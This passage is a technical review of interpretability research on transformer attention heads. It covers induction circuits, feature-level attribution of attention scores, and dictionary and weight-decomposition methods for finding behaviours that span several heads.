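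Pythia-1.4B has 25 candidate induction heads, whereas the design has one. The study doesn't establish whether they are copies, divide the work or respond to different things. It found that the connections between components are much less stable than the heads. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of connections recurred in all three runs on the same frequency band. Yet a circuit from one run worked just as well on another run's test data.

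The core's accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 when the researchers kept only the selected connections, and between 0.51 and 0.99 when they kept every outgoing connection from the core's components. The difference was greatest in Pythia-1.4B, at 85 percentage points. A set of heads can therefore be nearly sufficient even when a specific set of connections between them is not. The researchers think that computation can take many interchangeable routes and that ACDC keeps a somewhat arbitrary selection of them. In all but the smallest model, connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core had lost.

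These results come from one copying task with words of different frequencies, apart from a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement. The circuits treat each head as a single unit at all positions, so a head that performs several functions would look the same as a head that performs one.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared tasks ranging from addition to science questions in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the highest importance scores as its circuit. The circuits were consistent across examples, in that 88.6% of the parts in a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half the examples, or 78.4% with a second scoring method.

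These circuits are hardly specific to their tasks, however. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with the second method. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more task-specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but typically only about 4% of their parts recurred.

This is limited evidence about attention heads, because MLP blocks dominate the circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, only three of the 17 components shared by all six tasks' circuits were heads. One mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. The circuits also depend heavily on the scoring method. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 (shared parts divided by all parts), less than the 0.56 overlap between the first method's circuits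 for two different tasks.

A head can belong to many tasks' circuits and still perform a single function, as an induction head would if it copied names, numbers and code equally well. A lack of specificity therefore isn't evidence against the designs. To find out whether a general-purpose head performs one function or several, researchers have to examine what makes it attend.

### Explaining an attention score feature by feature

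QK attribution breaks down a head's attention score into interactions between recognisable pieces of information. First, a separately trained dictionary approximates each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features, such as "the current token is Aunt":

$$x_i = \sum_m a_{im} f_m + b + e_i.$$

Here $f_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $a_{im}$ is its strength at position $i$, $b$ is a constant, and $e_i$ is whatever the dictionary misses. Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

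$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n a_{im}\, a_{jn}\, f_m^\top W_{QK} f_n + \text{terms with } b \text{ and } e.$$

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the receiving position with one at the source. In the four-token circuit, the last A attends to B because of a single term, which pairs "current token is A" with "previous token is A" and contributes 10. Position 1 has two terms, 10 from the false label and −10 from the correction, so its score is zero. OV attribution breaks down the head's output in the same way, pairing features at the attended token with features that the head writes.

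*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applies QK attribution to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The model continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally".

Both steps of the induction design are present in a recognisable form. A small group of heads carries information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it becomes the feature "last token was Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" and copy it. But the heads in the first step attend largely because a first name meets a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", whereas the designed head attends by position alone. The heads in the second step look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. (Kamath and colleagues ignored position in this analysis, and expect it to matter when a text contains several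 titled names.)

With "Aunt Mary Sue", the literal rule and the looser one both appear. At the second "Mary", the feature "Mary" matches "token after Mary", and the query and key also match as names of an aunt or uncle. A single QK circuit thus adds up several matching rules that support the same answer. A test with random tokens would detect only the literal rule.

The copying step involves more than one head. To test their explanation, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" feature in the key computations of roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, and the model switched to generic names for aunts. They think they needed so many heads because later ones compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, weakening fewer than half as many was enough.

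They also found heads other than induction heads that fit a simple design. When the model checks whether a banana is yellow, "concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and "discordance heads" do so if they don't. The eigenvalues of the QK circuits are mostly positive in concordance heads and mostly negative in discordance heads, as expected if the former test for a match and the latter for a mismatch. The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Scaling up the output of one such head can flip the model's answer, but scaling up several together has a stronger effect.

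Kamath and colleagues say their labels describe a head's role on the prompt they studied, which they don't generally expect to be its only role. HeadVis, the tool Luger and colleagues released in May 2026, tests this by showing how a head behaves across a broad sample of text.

### Induction by sound

One of the heads that Luger and colleagues examined with HeadVis performs ordinary induction on some text but also attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of poetry to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hadn't appeared before, so this can't be literal induction. In the QK circuit, the strongest interaction is between a feature for the vowel sound at the end of the current line and a feature for a line break that follows the same sound. In the OV circuit, "current token is a line break" leads to "say a line break".

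The OV half works exactly as in the design. The QK half still compares the current token with what came just before the source, as in the design, but it compares sounds. Luger and colleagues found similar heads that match words across languages, antonyms, first items of different lists, and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Their evidence for the poetry head is an attribution for one pair of tokens, which shows how the head can work but doesn't establish how often it works that way.

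The translation head from 2022 is almost the opposite, since it passes the attention test but barely copies. So having one half of the induction design doesn't reliably predict having the other. The usual induction score also underrates heads that match by sound or meaning, because it counts only repeats of the same token. In Claude Haiku 3.5, literal copying is more common in early layers and looser matching is more common in middle ones.

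### Three jobs, or one job with many parts?

The line-width head does not meet the requirement of one job per head, because it links the parts of years, the pieces of long words, and successive line breaks. Each job on its own looks simple enough to design by hand. When the head links the parts of a year, for example, QK attribution finds that a "current token is 1" feature at the source interacts with a feature for the three digits that follow.

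Even this simple rule was incomplete. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly from 1000 to 1986 and then stopped. Neither the attention maps nor the attributions had revealed this limit, and nobody writing the head by hand would have had a reason to include it. Explanations that are correct for each example a researcher looks at may not give a correct rule. Luger and colleagues chose this head because its behaviours separate so well, and it is one of the cleanest cases they found.

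The answer-selection head is harder to judge. Kamath and colleagues studied heads that answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the option marked with a "correct answer" feature. They confirmed the mechanism by weakening this feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one. In ordinary text, none of the examples that most strongly activate the answer-selection head is a multiple-choice question. The head also attends to relevant content when the model classifies sentiment or follows a dialogue between two speakers.

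The evidence is mixed on whether these are separate jobs. The features involved don't overlap. For example, the one that signals an upcoming multiple-choice answer is never active together with the one that marks sentiment. But the head's queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud, whereas those of the line-width head form three clusters. The OV circuit also always copies the content at the attended position.

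Luger and colleagues then examined how the head's key matrix treats different features. For two features $f$ and $g$, they calculated

$$\cos(W_K f,\; W_K g) = \frac{f^\top W_K^\top W_K\, g}{\lVert W_K f\rVert\,\lVert W_K g\rVert}.$$

The features closest to "correct answer" by this measure also mark content as relevant in other kinds of text. They are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head maps them close together, as if they were instances of one thing. For the line-width head, the features closest to a year were all about years, so its jobs stay separate.

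These cosines call for caution because, unless a model's position encoding fixes the basis of a head's keys, changing that basis would change the cosines without affecting any attention score. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one job, which needs many directions because relevance takes many forms, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and a description as loose as "finds the relevant content" is hard to contradict.

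If they are right, the copying half of the design still holds, and so does the idea of one job per head, but the matching rule is too long to write down. The dozens of terms in such a QK circuit might all belong to one step, so counting them can't show whether a head is clean.

### A 98% result that covers only part of a head

The last HeadVis case shows that a head can pass a strict test and still not fit its label. A middle-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends mostly between places, people and teams. It attends from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", although Kidd is better known for playing for the Nets. In invented sentences, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, who played there, and from "Europe" to Zambia in a list of countries. The head seemed to attend to the item that doesn't belong.

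To test this, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one of them wasn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head with no preference among the cities would do this about 20% of the time.

They found the cause in the QK circuit. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied and the average country and city are subtracted, the similarity is −0.47 for a country and its own cities and about zero for a country and cities elsewhere. The head therefore attends less from a country to its own cities. This evidence is more reliable than the cosines for the answer-selection head, because a change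 of basis that preserves the attention scores can't alter the sign of a query–key similarity.

On ordinary text, the head's behavior was much less tidy. Some of the examples that activated it had nothing to do with places, and others involved places all in the same region, with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues concluded that they had isolated only part of what the head does, even with places.

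The two findings don't conflict. The test on 185 sentences measures how often the head behaves as expected when a text contains an odd city. The label "same-set suppression" also implies something about how often there is such a mismatch when the head is active. If a head were active on 1,000 tokens and only 50 involved a mismatched place, it could pass the test almost perfectly while the label explained 5% of its activity. The GPT-2 induction heads are a similar case, since tests on repeated random tokens show them copying but not pointing to positions.

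Narrow tests can also miss priority rules. Because tokens compete for attention, a head can attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind if not. A test without the first kind would reveal only the fallback. Luger and colleagues have so far analysed single pairs of tokens, which can't reveal such rules, and they don't know how common the rules are.

A third problem is that a head may attend to a position because of information other than the token there. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head, at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", put 87% of its attention on "a" in "we've had a real laugh". QK attribution showed that a feature for Zambia was active at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written the feature at "a". This is K-composition, which the induction design relies on.

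When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the 51 other African countries as replacements, the median was 0.27. So the head was responding to a mismatch between countries, but one of the countries was visible only in the residual stream. Someone reading only the attention map would have seen a link between two unrelated words and dismissed it as noise.

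## What do methods that ignore head boundaries find in language models?

The head may be the wrong unit to study if it can perform several functions and share each of them with other heads. Some researchers therefore train a second network to find the units. Most of these networks are sparse dictionaries, like the one used in QK attribution.

A common kind is the sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a vector $z$ from a small number of features:

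$$f_m = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_m \cdot z + b_m), \qquad \hat z = b + \sum_m f_m\, d_m.$$

The first formula gives the strength of feature $m$, and the second adds up the features' directions $d_m$. Training reduces the error between $z$ and $\hat z$ and penalises active features. A dictionary usually has many more features than $z$ has dimensions, but few are active at once. The average number of active features is called L0. Allowing more active features lowers the error, so a fair comparison of two dictionaries compares their L0 at the same error.

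### Autoencoders on attention outputs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small. They joined the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one long vector, taken before the output matrix, so that a feature could draw on several heads. Each feature's direction then has 12 slices, and the share of head $k$ in feature $m$ is

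$$h_{m,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{m,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{m,j}\rVert}.$$

If a feature has slices of length 3 and 1 for two heads and nothing for the rest, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25.

Between 3 and 21 features were active on an average token, depending on the layer. Kissane and colleagues sampled 30 features per layer and could interpret about 80% of them. Across the models they studied, they found hundreds of induction features, each for one token. For example, the "board" feature is active at the second "black" if "blackboard" appeared earlier.

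They then inspected the ten features with the highest share for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of heads perform at least two tasks. They also tested one of these multi-task heads without the autoencoder. Removing it hurt the model's performance more than removing any other head in its layer, both at copying digits and at completing web addresses.

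The 90% figure depends on a person's judgement of which features are related. For example, the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 would probably count as having several jobs, although it may have only one.

The features also helped explain why GPT-2 small has two seemingly redundant induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. The features of head 5.1 mostly involved repeats of at least two tokens, such as A B C ... A B. Kissane and colleagues confirmed the difference on real text by changing the first token of the second A B, so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to C, the token that should come next, fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. The two heads therefore have at least partly different functions. The 25 candidate induction heads in Pythia-1.4B may differ in similar ways.

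In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small's induction heads supply a pointer to the first "John". Kissane and colleagues found that this pointer records whether the repeated name came before or after "and". They replaced the output of the attention layers containing these heads with output from prompts that had other names and extra text, but the same order around "and". This preserved 93% of the gap between the two names' scores. Output from prompts that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and" preserved 43%.

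The head shares are only a rough measure of how widely a feature is spread across heads, because a change of basis inside a head can lengthen its part of the joined vector without changing the model's output. The autoencoders also describe only the heads' outputs, so they can't be used to explain why a head attends where it does.

### Features that mix attention patterns

A transcoder is a dictionary that reads a layer's input and predicts its output. Jermyn and colleagues extended the idea to attention with multi-token transcoders, which work in three steps:

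1. An encoder computes the strength $u_m(x_j)$ of each feature at every source position.
2. Each feature has a head loading vector, with one positive or negative number $\lambda^h_m$ per head. These numbers combine the original heads' attention patterns into one pattern for the feature, which moves its strength to other positions.
3. A decoder writes the feature's direction $d_m$ wherever the strength arrives.

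Leaving out constants, the predicted output at position $i$ is

$$\hat y_i = \sum_m d_m \sum_j \Bigl(\sum_h \lambda^h_m A^h_{ij}\Bigr)\, u_m(x_j).$$

The sum in brackets has the same form as effective subspace attention. With loadings of 2 and −1, a feature could recover the smooth decay that the two irregular heads produced together in the earlier example. The toy model that helped motivate this work, which has five attention units in two heads, combines patterns in the same way.

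Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features, each on a single layer of an 18-layer transformer. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. The induction features relied mainly on heads already known as induction heads, and several of these features often had almost identical head loadings. This supports the usual labels, because training set the loadings without using those labels.

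The main test compared these transcoders with versions in which each feature could use only one head's attention pattern. To reach the same error, the single-head versions usually needed two to four times as many active features. Their features were also harder to interpret and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues call this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition and describe all the work as preliminary.

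A gap of this size is what one would expect if features typically combined two to four heads, because a single-head dictionary can imitate such a feature only by using a separate feature for each head. But redundant heads can produce the same gap. Suppose two induction heads do the same job, each writing half of the answer, and neither attends perfectly:

| Text | Attention of head a | Attention of head b | Amount the layer copies | Mixed feature | Feature tied to head a |
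|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A single mixed feature predicts the output exactly. The single-head dictionary needs two features to do so, although the layer performs only one computation and either head could perform it alone. If the two heads had identical attention patterns, one single-head feature would also be enough. So the comparison is evidence that heads with different attention patterns contribute to the same output direction, but it doesn't show that the layer performs more computations than it has heads.

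The mixed dictionary also has a built-in advantage, since it can always set all but one loading to zero. Only the size of the gap is informative, and judging it would require running the same comparison on a model whose heads are known to work separately.

Head loadings can also mislead. A multi-token transcoder takes only attention patterns from the original heads and learns its own encoder and decoder. A large loading on a head shows that its pattern helps predict where information goes, but another head with a similar pattern might move that information through its OV circuit.

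Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries should jointly learn where information moves and what information moves. They trained the encoder only to describe the input, then reused its features in a single-head transcoder. These features were much harder to interpret. For a given L0, the error was comparable or substantially worse, except when very few features were active. The researchers conclude that the two halves of attention are probably linked, which is also how the hand-designed circuits treat them.

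### One dictionary for two layers

Jermyn and colleagues looked for attention features that span layers by training autoencoders on the heads' value vectors, which contain what each head reads at a position before attention moves it. They chose layers 4 and 10 of the same 18-layer model because these had the clearest induction heads. They trained one autoencoder on both layers together and one on each layer separately.

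The joint dictionary needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined to reach the same normalised error. With the same number of active features, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower. The advantage held across a wide range of sparsity penalties, and Jermyn and colleagues call it significant evidence of attention representations that span layers.

It is weaker evidence that a single computation spans layers. The four-token circuit could have a second complete induction head in a later layer, with both heads reading "current token is B" at the same position. Two separate dictionaries would each need a feature for this fact, while a joint dictionary would need only one, so the number of active features would halve even though each head performs the whole step by itself. Choosing two layers with clear induction heads makes such overlap particularly likely, and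 other pairs might share less.

### Thousands of small heads

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces the whole attention layer with thousands of small heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained such layers to reproduce the attention outputs of two language models. Each small head, called a unit here, reads one direction $w_v^m$ and writes one direction $w_o^m$. Its activation is

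$$z_i^m = \sum_{j \le i} A^m_{ij}\, (w_v^m \cdot x_j).$$

At each position, only the units with the largest activations write anything. Unlike a multi-token transcoder, Lorsa learns its own attention patterns.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |

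The units share QK circuits in groups of 64 or 128, and each circuit is as large as an original head's. He et al. wanted smaller circuits, but performance dropped sharply when they tried them. Jermyn et al. had a similar problem when they tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of one query direction and one key direction. The matching step may need many dimensions. In the four-token design, it already has a separate term for every token that might repeat.

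Lorsa recovered several familiar kinds of head in Pythia-160M: induction, name-mover and copy-suppression heads, successor heads (which continue sequences such as 1, 2, 3) and attention sinks (which attend to the first token). Most came in narrower versions, such as separate induction units for last names, abbreviations and Italian text.

In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found units for arithmetic. For "36+62=", three units fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

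He and colleagues estimated how far each unit is spread over the original heads. They calculated how much each head contributes to the unit's output, averaged over more than a million tokens, then counted the fewest heads that together supply over 90% of that output. In Pythia-160M, the only model for which they report this, about half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and the rest needed more.

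The paper's main text reports that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, but its appendix defines these as units that need three or more. The appendix also reports that the share is about half if units that need two heads are included.

Neither figure directly counts computations in superposition. A unit that gets 89% of its output from one head and 11% from another counts as spread over two heads. The contributions are averages, so a unit that depends on one head in some texts and another head in others might also count as spread. One unit performs induction for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5. Both are known induction heads, so they may be partly redundant, or they may differ in the way Kissane and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

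The results also depend on how well the replacement was trained. In He and colleagues' test of different starting weights for the QK circuits, about 11% of the variation in the attention output remained unexplained. Most units were inactive, despite efforts to tune the training. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes part of this to the starting weights, because random weights are not matched to the small subspace that attention outputs mostly occupy. Its method instead starts each group of units in the subspace of one original head, with that head's query and key weights. This sharply reduced the number of inactive parameters and improved the reconstruction. Starting each group from a single head might also change how many units end up spread across several heads, so the 25% may partly reflect He and colleagues' training method.

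Lorsa also covers only one layer at a time. He et al. looked for units in one layer that feed the queries or keys of units in another, as in the induction circuit, but their early attempts failed. They therefore recovered the familiar heads but not the links that would make them a circuit.

### One behaviour, many features

All three methods that describe attention outputs give each feature a single output direction. In the four-token circuit, the induction head copies four tokens, each with its own output direction, so a dictionary would divide the head into four features, each promoting one token. This is probably why Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features.

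Luger and colleagues think single output directions can, in principle, separate the functions of a polysemantic head and collect a feature that several heads share. But they raise a limitation of all three methods, which is that behaviours such as copying and counting upwards might make more sense as single units with many dimensions.

The splitting affects Lorsa's estimate because the estimate counts units rather than behaviours. Suppose a layer has one copying behaviour shared by two heads and 300 skip-trigrams, each in one head. If Lorsa divides the copying behaviour into 100 units and gives each skip-trigram one unit, 25% of its 400 units are spread over several heads, but only one of the 301 behaviours is. If shared behaviours tend to move fewer dimensions than others, counting units would instead understate the proportion of behaviours that are shared. The same restriction can't by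 itself explain the gap between mixed and single-head transcoders, because it applies to both.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to recover whole behaviours by grouping features with similar head loadings. Features in such a group share an attention pattern and differ only in what they move, so together they could form one multidimensional behaviour. They expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for induction. Instead, group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no sign of two distinct types. Features from the joint dictionary for layers 4 and 10 gave a very similar result. Real attention behaviours may therefore range continuously from moving a single direction to copying large parts of the residual stream.

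The units found by He and colleagues already come in groups because they share QK circuits. The researchers say that such a group closely resembles an original head, except that only a few units may be active. But units in the same group sometimes have no clear connection in meaning, so a group doesn't necessarily carry out a single behaviour either.

### Does the dictionary work the way the model does?

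A description that splits a behaviour is longer but can still be correct. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, distinguishes splitting from a more serious failure, in which a replacement for the layer produces the right outputs by a different method. An autoencoder trained on attention outputs describes only the information they contain, while a transcoder or Lorsa also describes how the layer computes them. That description can be wrong even when the reconstruction error is small.

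Olah's example is a network that computes the absolute value of each input number separately, using two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on this network normally learned the same solution. Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs identical, with the first three numbers equal to 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that activated on this input and produced the whole answer. The original network has no such feature, but adding it let the transcoder use one active feature in place of three. Stronger pressure for sparsity and more repetition both made such features more likely.

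Attention dictionaries could produce a similar error. Suppose two heads do separate jobs that nearly always occur together in a common phrase. A Lorsa layer can use one active unit instead of two by combining the heads' outputs into one direction. The measure from He and colleagues would then count that unit as spread over two heads, even though each head performs a separate computation in the model.

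*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that transcoders describing several layers at once can also misrepresent a circuit. In a toy model that computes logical functions, they can turn a circuit of several successive steps into a sum of one-step circuits with the same behaviour. A dictionary trained to give short descriptions might therefore hide the link between the two heads of an induction circuit. The value autoencoders for layers 4 and 10 avoid this problem because they only rebuild their input, but for the same reason they can't show how the layers compute anything together.

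These objections show only that the evidence could mislead. Lorsa's attention patterns at least aren't copies of the original heads' patterns. When He and colleagues fixed its QK circuits to the original ones, the unexplained variation rose from about 11.2% to 12.4%. The learned circuits therefore help the reconstruction, but this result can't show whether they recover patterns hidden in the original heads or introduce new ones.

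Olah suggests also checking whether the replacement responds to small changes in its input the way the original layer does. Adding this requirement to training removed the invented feature in the toy model. He doesn't recommend an exact match, because he expects superposition to blur the original layer's responses. He presents the whole note as very preliminary.

This question already matters in practice. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, He and colleagues' research group, OpenMOSS, now uses Lorsa and transcoders together to draw circuit diagrams for the language model Qwen3-1.7B. If a unit in such a diagram combines two separate computations, the diagram will wrongly show them as a single step.

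Luger, Jermyn and colleagues propose trying the existing methods on a few early-layer heads that people can already understand. The line-width head would be a good candidate. A dictionary that describes it correctly should contain separate groups of features for years, long words and line breaks, and its year features should stop responding to years after 1986, as the head does.

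## Is any behaviour in a language model known to exist only across heads?

Two papers from spring 2026 seem to give opposite answers. In April, Bushnaq and colleagues reported dividing the attention layers of a small language model into interpretable pieces, most of which act in several heads at once. In May, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some attentional features were spread over several heads, but "we have no confirmed example in a real LLM". They probably knew about the April paper, because Bushnaq and colleagues thank three of them for detailed technical comments. The two groups apply different standards, and the April paper's evidence is much stronger by one than by the other.

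### Splitting the weights into removable pieces

Transcoders and Lorsa learn a new function that imitates a layer. Adversarial parameter decomposition keeps the original function and divides up its weights instead. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, the parameter subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. A matrix may have more subcomponents than dimensions, so the method can also describe features in superposition.

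A second network estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each position in a text. This estimate, the causal importance $g_c$, lies between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers run the model with altered weights (leaving out the remainder here):

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full, depending on $r_c$. The model's predictions should stay the same for every choice of the $r_c$, so it must be possible to remove the unimportant subcomponents in any combination, wholly or partly. Two penalties keep the number of important subcomponents low, and one of them penalizes subcomponents more heavily if they are often important.

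This is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents together. In the two-head solution for skip-trigrams, one head predicts C after every B, and the other cancels this prediction if no A has appeared. After D ... B, removing both heads changes nothing, so a method that only removes them together could call both unimportant. Removing just one changes the prediction, so the stricter method counts both as important.

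Nobody can test every combination, so training uses a sample. Some of the $r_c$ are random, and a search adjusts others to do as much damage as possible, which is why the method is called adversarial. For example, after "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Without the adversarial search, Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of six subcomponents that raised this to 0.895 on their own, but adversarially setting the strengths of all the other subcomponents pushed it below 0.0005. With the search, the circuit grew to 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The six could produce the right answer, but they left out most of what the model needs to suppress other answers.

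The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of size 128. The method used about 10,000 subcomponents, with 205 important at a typical position. Making up to eight times as many subcomponents available hardly changed the number used, whereas transcoders used almost all the features they were given. The method therefore seems less prone than dictionary methods such as transcoders to producing ever narrower features.

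The decomposition is only approximate. Keeping just the subcomponents with an importance above zero raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. Some combinations of subcomponents also can't be removed without changing the model's predictions. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's is 0.83, and after 320 steps it is 40. Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness is possible, but they don't aim for complete robustness because a strong enough search could combine harmless interference from many unused parts into a large error.

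### One pair of subcomponents in several heads

The paper's main attention example is previous-token behaviour in the second layer. Head 1 (the paper numbers heads from 0 to 5) looks like the designed previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the preceding token on average. Several other heads in the layer also attend substantially to that token, though less than head 1 does.

To find out what these heads have in common, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the layer's query and key matrices. Each matrix stacks the weights of all six heads, so a subcomponent has one input direction $v_c$ but a separate output slice $u_c^h$ for each head $h$. The attention score in head $h$ then becomes

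$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c\cdot x_i)\,\Bigl[(u_c^h)^\top\,\Theta_{j-i}\,u_{c'}^h\Bigr]\,(v_{c'}\cdot x_j),$$

where $c$ runs over query subcomponents, $c'$ runs over key subcomponents, and $\Theta_{j-i}$ is the rotation that encodes distance. The factors outside the brackets depend on the text. The number in brackets is fixed by the weights for each head and distance. If both subcomponents are active everywhere at a similar strength, their pair simply makes the head prefer some distances to others.

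The layer uses only 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents for all six heads. One query subcomponent is important at 96.7% of tokens, and one key subcomponent at 99.8%. These two also have the largest weights, which are greatest in head 1 but substantial in other heads. In head 1 and several others, the number in brackets is large for recent tokens and small or negative for distant ones.

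Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent barely changed average attention. But this subcomponent also contributes to other attention behaviour, so removing it affects more than the previous-token step. A narrower intervention subtracts only this pair's term from the attention scores. On the example prompts, this eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid them strong or moderate attention.

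Bushnaq and colleagues then asked whether the heads move the same information. For each head, the matrix $M_h = W_{OV}^{h\top} W^h_{OV}$ describes which directions it reads and how strongly. The overlap between two heads is

$$S(M_a, M_b) = \frac{\langle M_a, M_b\rangle_F}{\lVert M_a\rVert_F\,\lVert M_b\rVert_F}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] \approx \frac{d_{head}}{d_{model}+d_{head}+1} = \frac{128}{897} \approx 0.14$$

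for random heads, where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The researchers also gave more weight to directions in which the model's activations vary, and simulated a new baseline for this version.

The heads' reading overlaps were close to the random level or slightly below it, and a similar measure for writing was close to random or slightly above. Bushnaq and colleagues describe these departures from the random level as very weak. The heads therefore seem to fetch mostly different information from the same place. If they do form one computation, they divide the work rather than duplicate it. A head of this size can read at most 128 of the 768 directions in the residual stream, while the five heads involved could together read up to 640.

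### Independent heads could produce the same subcomponents

Suppose a layer has two heads with unrelated jobs. Head a always needs the previous token, and head b always needs the token three places back. Both read the same constant signal, and each turns it into its own preference:

| Places back | Score in head a | Score in head b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 |

Since the two heads read the same direction, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent can describe both heads. Each subcomponent would span both heads and be active on every token, and removing either would destroy both heads' attention patterns. Yet neither head depends on the other, and no later layer has to combine their outputs.

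The training penalties would favour this merged description. With the published settings, a subcomponent that is fully important at $s$ positions in a training batch adds a penalty proportional to

$$s\,\bigl(1 + \tfrac12\log_2(1+s)\bigr).$$

Now let each head need its query weights at 1,000 positions. The penalty depends on how often they need them at the same time:

| Positions where both heads need them | One subcomponent per head | One merged subcomponent |
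|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 13,000 |
| 140 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 500 | 12,000 | 9,400 |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 |

If the heads never need the weights at the same time, the penalty is lower when they stay separate. Once they share more than about 14% of their positions, merging them lowers the penalty, and it halves the penalty for weights that both heads always need. One would therefore expect the method to merge the pair in the language model that is almost always active, whether or not the two heads work together.

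The adversarial search can't undo such a merger. Each $m_c$ scales a whole subcomponent, so training never removes one head's slice while keeping the other's.

### Which checks answer this objection?

Bushnaq and colleagues say that finding a subcomponent's weights in several heads is weak evidence, because subcomponents span all the heads of a layer by default. None of the query or key subcomponents in this layer lies entirely within one head.

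The third attention example shows that the method can give most heads almost no weight. One query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It mostly matters when an earlier "it", "there" or "here" activates one of two key subcomponents, as in "there is". It usually doesn't matter after "she" or "they", even though it still responds to the verb. Its weights are largest in head 3, smaller in head 5 and negligible in the other four. So the method doesn't spread every behaviour as broadly as the previous-token pair. But heads 3 and 5 might work independently, and the method might have merged them.

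The preference for short distances is the best answer to the objection. In the made-up example, the two heads share an input but attend to different places. In the language model, several heads use the same pair to attend to recent tokens, so their attention is similar too. This rules out a merger of completely unrelated attention patterns, but these could still be separate previous-token heads that each use what they fetch differently, since the most recent words are useful for many predictions.

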